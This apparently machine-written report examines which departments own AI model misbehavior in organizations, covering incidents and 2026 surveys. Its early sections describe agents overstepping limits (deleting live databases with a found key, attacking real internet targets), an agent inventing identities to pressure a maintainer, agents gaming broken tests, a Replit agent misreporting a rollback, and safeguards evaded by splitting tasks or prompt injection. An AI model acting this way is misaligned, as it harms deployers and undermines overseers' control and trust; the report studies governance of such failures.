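# Who Owns Model Misbehavior Inside Organizations That Deploy AI

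## Misbehavior, departments and what an owner has to do

Companies and public bodies use AI models to answer customers, write software, sort documents and run parts of their operations. Sometimes a model gives a harmful answer or takes an action that nobody authorized. Someone in the organization then has to notice the problem, stop it, find the cause, fix it and answer to anyone harmed. Most organizations divide this work among departments that predate AI models and were developed to handle other problems, such as break-ins, lawsuits and software faults. Some AI failures don't resemble any of these, so it is less clear which department is responsible for them.

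### Agents, deployers and suppliers

An AI agent takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. For example, an agent connected to the payment system can issue a refund instead of just explaining how to get one, as a chatbot would. The damage an agent can do depends largely on its permissions, meaning the systems and data its account is allowed to read or change.

The deployer is the organization that uses an AI system in its own work or services. The supplier is the company that trains the model or sells the product built on it. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction. A "provider" develops a system and markets it, or puts it into service, under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority for anything except personal, non-professional purposes. A bank that builds an agent on a rented model and runs it under the bank's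 name could well be both provider and deployer.

### Four ways for a model to do harm

From here on, misbehavior means any harmful or unauthorized output or action by a deployed model, whatever the cause. The causes differ a good deal, but people often conflate them.

Misuse occurs when a person with access directs the model to do harm. For example, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation describes a hacking group that split a cyber campaign into pieces and gave them to separate sub-agents so that the models' safeguards would not detect the whole campaign.

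In an outside attack, someone without authorization gets into a system or manipulates it. In April 2026, unauthorized users reached Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model for cybersecurity work, through a third-party contractor, according to *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. Attackers can also manipulate an agent without logging in. In a prompt injection, they hide instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a code file, and the agent carries them out.

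An AI agent can cause harm through an ordinary error, without ill will from anybody. PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database and backups in nine seconds on April 24, 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives founder Jer Crane's account. The coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem in a test environment. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete some stored data at Railway, the firm's cloud provider. That storage also held the live data. Railway says it later restored everything.

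In an alignment failure, the model pursues something other than what the deployer wanted, and no attacker is needed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered one in July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people and organizations on the open internet. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

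The boundaries between these four are blurry. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a similar scheme, but it has no separate class for outside attacks and adds one for harms that arise among many actors with no single one at fault. It classes harm as misalignment if the system knowingly caused it against the developer's intent, and as a mistake if the system did not know that harm would follow. Shah, Irpan and colleagues also warn that real cases will often mix the areas.

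PocketOS shows how hard the test is to apply. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes the deletion as a mistake, made after the agent misread a routine task. That seems right for the live data, since the agent apparently lacked information about what the storage held. But Crane had configured explicit safety rules, and missing information is less able to explain why the agent ran a destructive command that nobody asked for. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed. This is weak evidence, because a model can generate a fluent apology without reliable access to what caused its behavior.

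### The evidence for alignment failures

The best controlled evidence so far comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a Harvard Business School paper that reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents. Each live model session that submitted work counted as one agent. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests but let agents opt out by writing "ABORT" and explaining why.

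When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labeled accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked fairly well when the cheat had no label (20% still cheated) but badly when the system had accepted it (82%).

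Models differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat and never copied one. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a broken test. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often cheating starts on its own in a company.

In one experiment, a single sentence in the instructions, telling agents that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, was enough to cause cheating among agents working alone with no teammate to copy. Of the 68 agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty team file and no such sentence. In a company, an engineer or a product manager would write that sentence, probably without thinking of it as a decision about risk. The resulting misbehavior involves no intruder, and no data leaves the company.

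Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests, which a setup error had left connected to the internet. It first described these events as closer to operational failures. A longer investigation led it to reclassify them within months as two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and recklessness. The company thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to conduct a cyberattack. AISI's tests also ran with the suppliers' cyber safeguards switched off. Still, a department that takes only one category of problem could gain or lose a case when it is reclassified, long after the first hour, when someone had to act.

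### Five departments and three lines

Security protects systems and data from intruders and leads the response when one gets in. Legal and privacy staff deal with contracts, claims, regulators and personal data. Engineering and machine learning teams build or connect the model, write its instructions and control the software around it. Product and business units decide what the system is for and are the first to hear from unhappy customers. Risk, compliance and audit staff write internal rules, check whether the others follow them and report to the board. In small organizations, one person does several of these jobs.

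Larger organizations often arrange the same people by the "three lines", a model maintained by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association. The current version, one of the IIA's *Statements of Position*, dates from July 8, 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes the roles. The first line is management and operations, who own the risks of their daily work. The second line is specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line, internal audit, independently assesses the whole and makes no management decisions.

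In principle, this means that whoever runs the activity in which an agent works owns the agent's misbehavior, but several managers may fit that description. For example, the head of customer service runs the refund desk, while an engineering manager runs the refund agent. A department's name also doesn't show which line it belongs to. The IIA's British affiliate lists IT among the second-line functions, alongside compliance and risk management, but an IT team that operates an agent every day is doing first-line work.

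The lines also have to communicate with each other, and many do so poorly. The IIA's *Tone at the Top* (2026), a bulletin for boards, cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which only 9% reported a mature arrangement for combining their work.

### Doing a task and being accountable for it

A second tool, the RACI chart, works task by task. It is a grid with tasks down the side and people or roles across the top. Each cell holds one of four letters. New Mexico State University's *RACI Matrix Quick Guide* (2026) explains them briefly. The responsible person (R) does the work. The accountable person (A) answers for the result and the decision. People marked C give advice beforehand, and people marked I receive updates.

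Suppose a responsibility chart has a row for "switch off the refund agent". The engineer on call is responsible because they have access to the switch. The head of customer service is accountable, legal advises, and finance is informed. If the agent keeps paying refunds all weekend because the engineer was waiting for permission, the head of customer service has to answer for it, despite never having touched the software.

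Guides differ on whether more than one person can be responsible (R) for a task. New Mexico State allows it where a task needs it, while *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)*, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), discourages it. UCSF and the University of Oxford (2020) both allow only one accountable person (A) in each row, and Oxford's guide adds that those who do the work answer directly to that person.

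Oxford recommends the chart partly because it exposes gaps in responsibility, but it does so only for tasks that someone thought to list. A chart with a row for "respond to a data breach" and none for "respond when the agent games its own tests" will look complete, because a missing row leaves no empty cell.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or pay a penalty, and a company can be liable even if no employee was accountable for anything. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* treats accountability, responsibility and liability as related but different, and bases what each party should do on its role, the context and its ability to act.

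### The six duties

The last condition, the ability to act, is the useful one for defining an owner. Here, an owner is the person or team that must act when a system misbehaves and has the power to do so. Acting involves six duties, each with different requirements.

| Duty | What the owner does | What the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Decides whether a system may go into use, for what purpose and with which permissions | Authority to refuse |
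| Watch | Follows what the system does and spots trouble | Logs, and a sense of what normal looks like |
| Stop | Switches the system off or cuts its permissions | A working switch and leave to use it |
| Explain | Finds out what happened and why | Records, and sometimes access to the model's internals |
| Repair | Undoes the damage and changes the system | Control of the code, the settings or the training |
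| Answer | Faces customers, regulators, courts and the board | Standing to speak for the organization, and a budget |

AISI's incident shows how these tasks can be separated even in a body that specializes in AI risk. The institute had approved open internet access for its tests when models were weaker, and by its own account did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Its security team noticed the problem when general monitoring flagged data leaving through the Tor anonymity network. Nobody had built monitoring to follow the agents as they worked, and the general monitoring might not have raised an alert if the agent had used an ordinary connection. The team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. By then the institute had declared a security incident, meaning an event that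 an organization formally records and responds to. AISI did not publish a follow-up with "alignment failures" in its title until October 23.

A deployer may be unable to explain or repair a model's misbehavior. Anthropic studied its own incidents by rerunning its models from chosen points with altered evidence, examining their internal activations and searching their training data. A customer who rents a model could do some of the rerunning but could not examine the activations or search the training data. The software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had a milder form of this problem in July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes and then wrongly told him that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand, but the lasting repair, an automatic separation of test databases from live ones, had to come from Replit, as Fortune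 (2025) reported.

One person may hold some duties and not others because different teams control the logs, the switch and the budget, while another company holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). Organizations also split some duties on purpose. For example, an auditor who had approved an agent could hardly give an independent opinion on the approval. A split is not a defect as long as somebody holds each duty and the holders know about each other.

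Organizations have long had procedures for sending break-ins and data leaks to a team that must respond. An agent that cheats to pass its tests or breaks a rule to finish its task may not trigger any of these procedures. The question to settle from the evidence is whether the usual division of work gives all six duties an owner when a failure involves no attacker or data breach, or leaves some unassigned.

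## What surveys say about who is responsible

In 2026 at least seven organizations surveyed people in business about who is responsible for AI or for the harm it does. The answers included security teams, engineers, technology chiefs and boards. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) adds the vendor to those who might be blamed. The surveys contain some evidence of missing owners, but the variety of answers is not itself evidence that nobody is in charge.

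### The job titles in the answers

A company's board of directors oversees it on behalf of the shareholders and hires the chief executive officer (CEO). The "C-suite" is the CEO and the other executives with "chief" in their titles. The chief information officer (CIO) normally runs the company's internal computer systems, and the chief technology officer (CTO) normally leads the technology it builds or sells, though the two jobs overlap at many firms. The chief information security officer (CISO) runs the defense against intruders and often reports to the CIO. The chief financial officer (CFO) manages the company's finances. Some companies now have a chief AI officer as well. Vice presidents work below the C-suite, closer to the departments that use AI systems daily.

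### Responsibility for what an agent does

The survey question closest to everyday misbehavior comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a cloud security nonprofit, which surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports who they thought was responsible when an agent takes an "unintended or undesired action". Of the respondents, 28% named security or IT teams, 25% named development or engineering teams, and 18% named business or product owners. Another 9% said several teams share responsibility, 6% named the employee who started the agent, and 15% were unsure.

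The top two answers, at 28% and 25%, are effectively tied, because even a perfectly random sample of 228 respondents would have a margin of error of about six points on each figure. "Security or IT" also combines two departments that may have different bosses. The word "responsible" is ambiguous too. It could mean the engineer who has to fix the agent or the manager who has to answer for it, two roles that a responsibility chart would list separately.

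Baron found that 18% of organizations used no agents. If people from those organizations answered the question, they were describing what they expected to happen, and some of the 15% may be unsure only because the matter has never come up.

ISACA is a professional association for people who audit, secure and govern computer systems. ISACA (2026) asked more than 3,400 professionals in those fields and in privacy and emerging technology who at their workplace would be "ultimately responsible" if an AI system caused harm or made a serious mistake. Of the respondents, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the CIO or CTO and 13% the CISO, while 20% did not know. The word "ultimately" probably led more of them to name senior people, since a respondent could believe that engineers must stop and repair the system and still name the board.

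The results vary by region. ISACA (2026) surveyed 681 people in Europe between February 6 and 22, and 38% named the board or an executive. In Oceania, half named boards and executive leadership, according to KBI.Media's *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find* (2026). Attitudes to directors' duties may differ between regions, or the press releases may group the answers differently, since "an executive" could include a CIO. In Europe, 20% did not know, the same share as worldwide.

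People may name the board as responsible without trusting it to handle AI risks. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), only 38% of respondents were confident in their board's understanding of AI risks and its action against them.

WitnessAI, which sells security software for AI, hired The Harris Poll to survey 300 executives at US organizations with at least 1,000 employees. The survey ran from May 11 to June 1, 2026, and included 100 C-suite executives and 200 vice presidents with some say in AI decisions. WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026) gives results for two questions: which role is primarily responsible for managing and reducing AI risk, and who is primarily liable when an agent causes financial or regulatory harm.

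The same 300 people answered both questions. The CIO led each time, with 30% for managing the risk and 26% for liability. The CISO fell from 15% to 6%, and "shared" rose from 14% to 18%. So at least about 27 people must have named the CISO as the manager of the risk but somebody else as liable for it. These are executives' opinions, and a court might well hold the company liable rather than any of these officers.

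A study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School also found a split among managers. Bramwell (October 2026) reported in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* that managers find it unclear whom to hold responsible as companies give AI systems more autonomy. This is at least partly a question about fairness, because a manager can know who is formally responsible and still doubt that the person deserves the blame.

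### Who leads, sets the rules and buys

Older surveys focused less on agents than on governance, meaning the policies, reviews and compliance work around AI. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024 and published the results with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) found that privacy teams and legal and compliance teams each had primary responsibility for AI governance in 22% of organizations. IT had it in 17%, data governance teams in 10%, ethics and compliance in 6% and security in 5%. Sentinella and colleagues saw no clear best practice for which team should be responsible.

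Pearl Meyer, a firm that advises companies on executive pay and leadership, surveyed 108 directors and executives in February and March 2026. Gerut (2026) reports in *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn't agree* that 90% of the directors said responsibility for leading AI belongs with the C-suite and its direct reports. The executives disagreed about who is accountable for AI strategy. Of them, 32% named the C-suite as a group, 27% named individual business leaders, 22% named the level just below the C-suite, and 17% named heads of functions such as finance and legal.

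Comparing the directors' 90% with the executives' 32% would be unfair, because the directors' figure covers both the C-suite and the level below it, which the executives' results count separately. Combining those two levels gives 54% of executives. Adding the heads of finance and legal, who are usually in the C-suite or one step below it, brings the total to 71%, which is still lower than the directors' 90%.

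Peter Thies, who cowrote the survey report, told Gerut that executives worry less about who owns AI because so many of them are involved with it. Only 22% of C-suite respondents put clear ownership and decision rights among the top three factors in being ready for AI, compared with 45% of directors. These findings are about strategy, and a company can be unclear about who leads on AI but still know exactly who is responsible for switching off the refund agent.

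Schellman, a firm that sells audits and AI assessments, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from WitnessAI. Between April 13 and May 11, 2026, the polling firm Researchscape surveyed 525 US professionals for Schellman, all involved in AI governance at companies with at least 500 employees and $100 million in annual revenue (Schellman, 2026). *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026), Schellman's report, found that most organizations can easily name an owner for AI decisions. In 42% of them, the CIO or head of IT decides which AI to buy and adopt, compared with 16% for the chief data or AI officer and 10% for the CEO.

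Schellman argues that one person has too much responsibility in most of these organizations, because the executive who approves a tool also answers for its failures and so has a reason to rate it as low-risk. It also thinks that few companies know what happens once a risk turns into an incident. If so, someone is responsible for approval, but there may be no one responsible for the later duties, though purchasing figures aren't enough to tell.

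### Accountable for systems they don't control

For *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), the IBM Institute for Business Value and Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 geographies and 19 industries between January and April 2026. Two-thirds said they were accountable for outcomes in systems they did not fully control. Their other answers suggest why, since about 70% said that teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track, and more than two-thirds said that business units bypassed IT to adopt AI. Eighty percent reported orders from the CEO to transform the business with AI.

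Even when a company names an owner, that person may lack the power to act. For example, a CIO may have a duty to act on problems with an agent that the marketing department bought without asking, but no power to do so. Respondents to the WitnessAI and Schellman surveys named the CIO more often than any other individual, so this problem could affect many of the companies that appear to have a clear owner.

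It is hard to judge how serious this is. Hardly any executive "fully" controls the things they answer for. A hospital director, for example, does not control every surgeon. IBM's figure would be more informative if it could be compared with the same executives' answers about payroll software or the company website. Technology chiefs also have an interest in arguing that they need more control, and IBM sells cloud systems, AI and consulting to executives who want it.

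IBM (2026) states in its announcement that companies that built controls into their AI systems had 25% fewer agent incidents and deployed 16 times as many agents as companies that relied on manual governance. But IBM's measure of governance maturity combines clear ownership with six other features: access controls, activity monitoring, override mechanisms, risk assessment before deployment, rollback procedures and a formal governance framework. The result therefore doesn't show how much ownership contributed. The IBM Institute for Business Value also warns readers not to treat the associations it reports as proof of cause.

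IBM recommends dividing the six duties among several teams instead of giving them all to one department. Platform teams, who run the shared technology, would own the logs and the means of rolling back an agent. Risk and compliance staff would set the thresholds and escalation rules. Business teams would own the results of each use and handle exceptions, while an incident response team would keep shutdown and recovery procedures ready.

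### The surveys side by side

| Survey | When and who | Question | Main answers | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinella and colleagues | Spring 2024; over 670 people, 45 countries and territories | Who has primary responsibility for AI governance? | Privacy 22%, legal and compliance 22%, IT 17% | Privacy association; AI governance software |
| Baron | January 2026; 228 IT and security professionals | Who is responsible for an agent's unintended action? | Security or IT 28%, engineering 25%, business or product 18%, unsure 15% | Access control for agents |
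| ISACA | Early 2026; over 3,400 audit, security, governance and privacy professionals | Who is ultimately responsible for harm or serious error? | Board or executives 28%, do not know 20%, CIO or CTO 18%, CISO 13% | Training and credentials |
| Gerut, on Pearl Meyer | February and March 2026; 108 directors and executives | Who is accountable for AI strategy? (executives only) | C-suite 32%, business leaders 27%, level below C-suite 22%, heads of functions 17% | Pay and leadership advice |
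| IBM Institute for Business Value | January to April 2026; 2,000 technology chiefs | Do you answer for systems you don't fully control? | Yes, two-thirds | Cloud, AI and consulting |
| Schellman | April and May 2026; 525 US professionals | Who decides on buying and adopting AI? | CIO or head of IT 42%, chief data or AI officer 16%, CEO 10% | Audits and assessments |
| WitnessAI | May and June 2026; 300 US executives | Who primarily manages AI risk? | CIO 30%, CISO 15%, shared 14% | AI security software |
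| WitnessAI | Same | Who is primarily liable for an agent's harm? | CIO 26%, shared 18%, CISO 6% | Same |

The survey questions cover different duties. Buying is part of approving a system, and liability is part of answering for it. "Managing risk" could mean almost anything from watching to repair, and strategy is not one of the six duties. A company could truthfully give a different answer in every row without leaving any duty unassigned. For example, the CIO might choose the system, an engineer might repair it, and the board might answer to the regulator.

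### What disagreement between companies can prove

A survey can show no agreement on which department owns agent misbehavior even when every company has a clear owner. If 100 companies each had one named owner who knew about the job and had the power to do it, 40 of those owners might work in security or IT, 35 in engineering and 25 in a business unit. No department would have a majority, and the result could be reported as disagreement over who owns AI. Conversely, if all 100 companies named the CIO, the survey would show complete agreement even if half of the CIOs had no way to switch the agents off.

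WitnessAI wrongly concludes that AI risk has "no consensus owner" when no role gets a majority. Different companies can assign the risk to different roles and still each have a clear owner. It matters more whether people inside one company would name the same person, and a researcher would have to question several colleagues separately and compare their answers to find out.

The WitnessAI survey comes closest to such a test because it compares executives by rank. Among vice presidents, 20% said that several roles share responsibility for managing AI risk, compared with 4% of C-suite executives. Chance would rarely produce so wide a gap in random samples of this size (about 40 of 200 vice presidents and four of 100 C-suite executives). On liability, 21% of vice presidents and 11% of C-suite executives chose "shared", which is weaker evidence of a real difference. The published method describes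 two groups of executives but no pairs from the same company, so the results don't show how often vice presidents disagreed with their own bosses.

WitnessAI concludes that shared ownership "often functions as no ownership at all." That may be true, but the survey did not measure what happened in companies with shared ownership. Top executives and vice presidents may also have answered differently because they understood "responsible" differently. If an executive thinks of the one person who answers for the result and a vice president thinks of the four teams that do the work, both could be describing the same clear responsibility chart.

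A less innocent explanation is that organizations look more orderly to the people at the top. In the same survey, 68% of the C-suite but only 46% of vice presidents were fully confident in their visibility into the AI tools and agents that use company data. Similarly, every board director in a Pearl Meyer survey thought the senior team was cohesive, but 34% of C-suite executives disagreed. If the pattern is general, surveys that rely on the most senior people will tend to miss gaps in ownership.

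### Respondents and sponsors

Respondents may also name the department they know best. The association for privacy professionals found privacy teams tied for first place and security at 5%, while security or IT came first in a survey of IT and security staff. That pattern is consistent with such a bias, but the two surveys were almost two years apart and used different questions. Agents became much more common in that time, and an agent with access to live systems looks more like a security matter than a chatbot policy does. ISACA's result is evidence against the bias, because its respondents included many security professionals but named the board or executives more than twice as often as the CISO. A breakdown by respondents' own departments would help settle this.

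Nearly all the sponsors sell something that would help with the problem they found. Aembit, which sells access controls for agents, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's survey and helped write the questionnaire. In the Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), Aembit's chief executive, David Goldschlag, calls agents without identity-level access controls a risk that organizations "can't afford to ignore." ISACA offered three new AI credentials along with its poll. The sponsors' interests don't make the percentages false, but they affect which questions a survey includes and which answers reach the headline.

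WitnessAI and Schellman surveyed people at large US companies within weeks of each other. WitnessAI, which sells monitoring, concluded that responsibility was too scattered, while Schellman, which sells outside assessments, concluded that it was too concentrated. Their numbers are easier to reconcile than their conclusions, because the CIO leads in both surveys without a majority in either, as one would expect if many companies have a single owner but put that person in different departments.

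### The nearest evidence of a missing owner

The most direct survey evidence of a missing owner comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, which asked who determines how agents log in and what they can reach. Baron reports that 9% of respondents said their organization had no clear owner for this. That is stronger evidence than respondents being unable to name an owner. But these were only about 20 of 228 people, and the question was about agents' access. A company might have no clear owner for that and still have a team that responds when an agent does damage.

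The same survey's question about unintended actions has no comparable figure. The six published answers add up to 101% because of rounding, which leaves no share for "nobody". Anyone whose company had no owner for such actions would presumably have had to choose "unsure" or "shared". The 15% who were unsure could include employees whose companies have never decided as well as employees who don't know what their company decided.

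ISACA's 20% has the same ambiguity but represents far more people, around 680. Some will have a good policy that they have never read. Still, these are auditors, security staff and governance specialists, the people most likely to notice a failing system and need to report it. An owner they can't name will be of little help in the first hour. A larger share of respondents, 56%, did not know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system after a security incident.

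The real share of companies without an owner could be higher or lower than these figures. The "do not know" answers overstate it because they include employees who are unaware that their company has an owner. But Schellman surveyed only people involved in AI governance, and WitnessAI surveyed only executives with input into AI decisions, so companies where nobody does that work were very unlikely to appear in either sample.

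None of these questions separates failures by cause. An "unintended action" might result from a prompt injection, a plain error or an agent that cheats on its tests, and a respondent who pictured an attack would naturally think of security. So the surveys can't show whether failures without an attacker are more likely to lack an owner.

IBM's incident figures suggest that the problem is common. The executives it surveyed reported an average of 54 agent incidents in the previous year, counting anything unintended or harmful that a person had to correct. About 17% were severe and took more than four hours to contain. IBM states that 37% of the severe incidents resulted in data exposure or a security breach, 33% caused failures that spread from system to system, and 17% caused compliance problems. Some of the severe incidents outside the first group may also have involved intruders, since an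 attack can start a system failure. But if those proportions are roughly right, a company that sends only data breaches to its incident team would have no ready procedure for more than half of its worst agent failures.

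## What each department takes charge of and what it leaves out

A company can name an owner on a survey form and still have nobody who would notice a particular failure. Each of the five departments opens a case only in response to its own triggers, such as an alarm, a complaint or a scheduled audit.

### Security

Security staff open a case when they see signs of an intruder, such as a strange login or data leaving the network. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They note that conventional security reporting assumes an attacker who exploits a weakness and a victim who runs the system. They also distinguish security, which protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. Most large companies have a security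 department, but few deployers are likely to have a department for safety in this sense.

Security's usual evidence is logs of who signed in, what they opened and where data went. For agents, Pustozerova and colleagues would also log tool use, messages between agents, and everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory. Much of this would also help explain an alignment failure, so security may hold the best records of a case it doesn't consider its responsibility.

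Security can usually block accounts and isolate machines. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists further steps for responders, including quarantining poisoned documents and rolling back to an earlier model version. Switching off a business application is more delicate because another department depends on it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for clearly defined authority to disable applications, which suggests that not every response team has it.

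Security staff have little reason to keep a case in which an agent did something foolish through its own account and within its permissions. The consultancy Deloitte advises security chiefs to help define controls and escalation rules "without becoming the default owner of the business outcome". But it also wants monitoring to detect "goal deviation" alongside stolen privileges and unusual data access. If a company followed this advice, its security staff would watch for alignment failures that someone else was responsible for. Deloitte sells advice on cyber risk, so it has an interest in its clients' security chiefs having a broad role.

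Security staff are not always sure who is accountable for the models in their own department. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of language models in security operations centers, one manager asked, "If an LLM makes a mistake, who is responsible?"

### Engineering and machine learning

The fullest record of how engineers handle AI failures comes from a supplier, Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the company's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Software monitors opened most of the cases. One, for example, raised a serious incident when more than 4% of calls to a service had failed over the past hour.

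Monitors of this kind detect broken services much better than bad answers. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents and 13.7% of those at other cloud services. In 14.5% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, a service ran normally but returned invalid output, or a content filter malfunctioned. Users often had to report these incidents. Most of the rest were slow or failing services and failed deployments.

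Most incidents stayed with the first team assigned to them. Engineers reassigned 14.3% of the incidents that people reported and about 9% of those that monitors detected. But the study included only logged incidents that engineers had already contained or resolved, so it can't show how many bad answers never became incidents. The records also end before agents were common, and nearly half of the services were still in development or preview.

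*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) argues that agents make this blind spot worse. Conventional alarms go off when software crashes, errors pass a threshold or a service falls short of its promised performance. An agent can do harm without any of these happening, so someone has to understand what the agent did to detect the harm. The argument is based on how alarms work rather than on measurements, but it fits the Microsoft figures.

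Engineers have the most power to change the system. They can rewrite its instructions, restrict its tools or restore an older version. But they may close a case too soon because they can't reproduce it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reran reported incidents with current models, and the agents repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in control runs. At those rates, an engineer who reran a case once would miss the mistake at least two times in three. The cause is also hard to find. A deletion, for example, could come from a careless model, too much authority or a misunderstood task, and each needs a different fix.

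Engineers also pass cases to others in the supply chain. About 10% of the fixes in the Microsoft study happened outside the company, and some were advice to customers to change their prompts. That may well be the right advice, but a deployer that was waiting for the supplier to repair the model then has to fix the problem itself.

This habit is older than today's agents. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who built AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm but thought preventing it was someone else's job. One engineer, who had assembled a translation demonstration from existing parts, held the client who would deploy it ultimately responsible. Another had no time set aside for such questions because nobody higher up had asked for the work. Widder and Nafus attribute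 this partly to modularity, the practice of building software in self-contained parts so that nobody needs to understand how anyone else's part works inside. Modularity works well for software, and they think engineers came to treat responsibility the same way.

The interviewees paid attention to bias and privacy, which they knew about from scandals and laws. Many interviewees built components for others to use, so the findings apply less directly to an engineer at a retailer or a hospital, who can see the customers. But even a technical lead whose company sold directly to clients was glad to have program managers as a "buffer" against users.

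*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes supply chains with so few records that each participant can plausibly blame another. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. More than 120 reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than building and releasing AI. But companies have created more specialized jobs since 2023, and some teams now keep databases of failures that users report, which give a deployer at least one place to record a bad answer that set off no alarm.

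### Product and business units

Product managers usually choose how to measure a system's success, and they open a case when customers complain or an important metric falls. They can change the target, delay a release or ask engineers for a fix, and other staff often see them as the decision-makers.

For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product work across several countries. The interviewees said they upheld standards set by senior management rather than making their own ethical decisions. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team was handling responsible use. One trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool, but those colleagues may also have assumed that someone else had checked it.

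Rewards have the same effect. An interviewee told Smith and colleagues that promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff". In the survey, 77% of respondents said it was unclear what responsibility looked like, and 37% cited a lack of incentives. About 47% had taken steps to protect data privacy, while 25% had audited generative AI tools and 14% had tested them by trying to make them fail. Like the engineers in 2022, respondents paid more attention to privacy than to failures that have no established procedure.

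Company policy may encourage adversarial testing. Respondents whose employers had a generative AI policy had about 14 times the odds of reporting it, but this is a correlation, and careful companies may do both. Only about half the respondents gave their role as product manager, and the questions covered responsible use in general, so we can't infer from the study what product managers would do when an agent misbehaves. A manager who received one odd complaint might reasonably settle it with that customer or send it to engineering as a bug.

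### Legal and privacy

Lawyers usually get involved when someone makes a claim, a regulator writes to the company or a contract is in dispute. Privacy staff respond to leaks. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines a personal data breach as a security breach that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorized access to it. Lawyers and privacy staff both work mainly from contracts, correspondence and records of how the company uses data. They can advise against a release, negotiate with a supplier or settle a claim, but they normally need engineers to change the system.

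In *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, Troester-Falk argues that privacy teams should keep jobs such as risk assessment and vendor checks, but send adversarial testing to security, bias testing to data scientists, and the technical controls on agents to platform or engineering teams. Troester-Falk thinks privacy teams often take on such outside work because nobody else has claimed it, and warns that the receiving team may be overloaded or may not exist. A redirected task can therefore end up with no owner. The article is one practitioner's opinion, but it describes the handoff more precisely than the surveys do.

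It is unclear how much AI work privacy teams already have. AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* cites IAPP research in which 67% of respondents said the privacy function had primary responsibility for AI governance. Sentinella and colleagues had put the figure at 22% in 2024. Some of the rise may be real, but Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI governance center, told AdExchanger that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias".

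### Risk, compliance and audit

Risk and compliance staff review a system before launch and again at set intervals, or sooner if it breaches an internal limit. They read documentation and test results, and they can demand changes or recommend against using the system. Internal auditors check whether those reviews happened and were done well. In a Deloitte survey of 662 technology leaders, only 11% named legal, compliance and risk as critical to their objectives.

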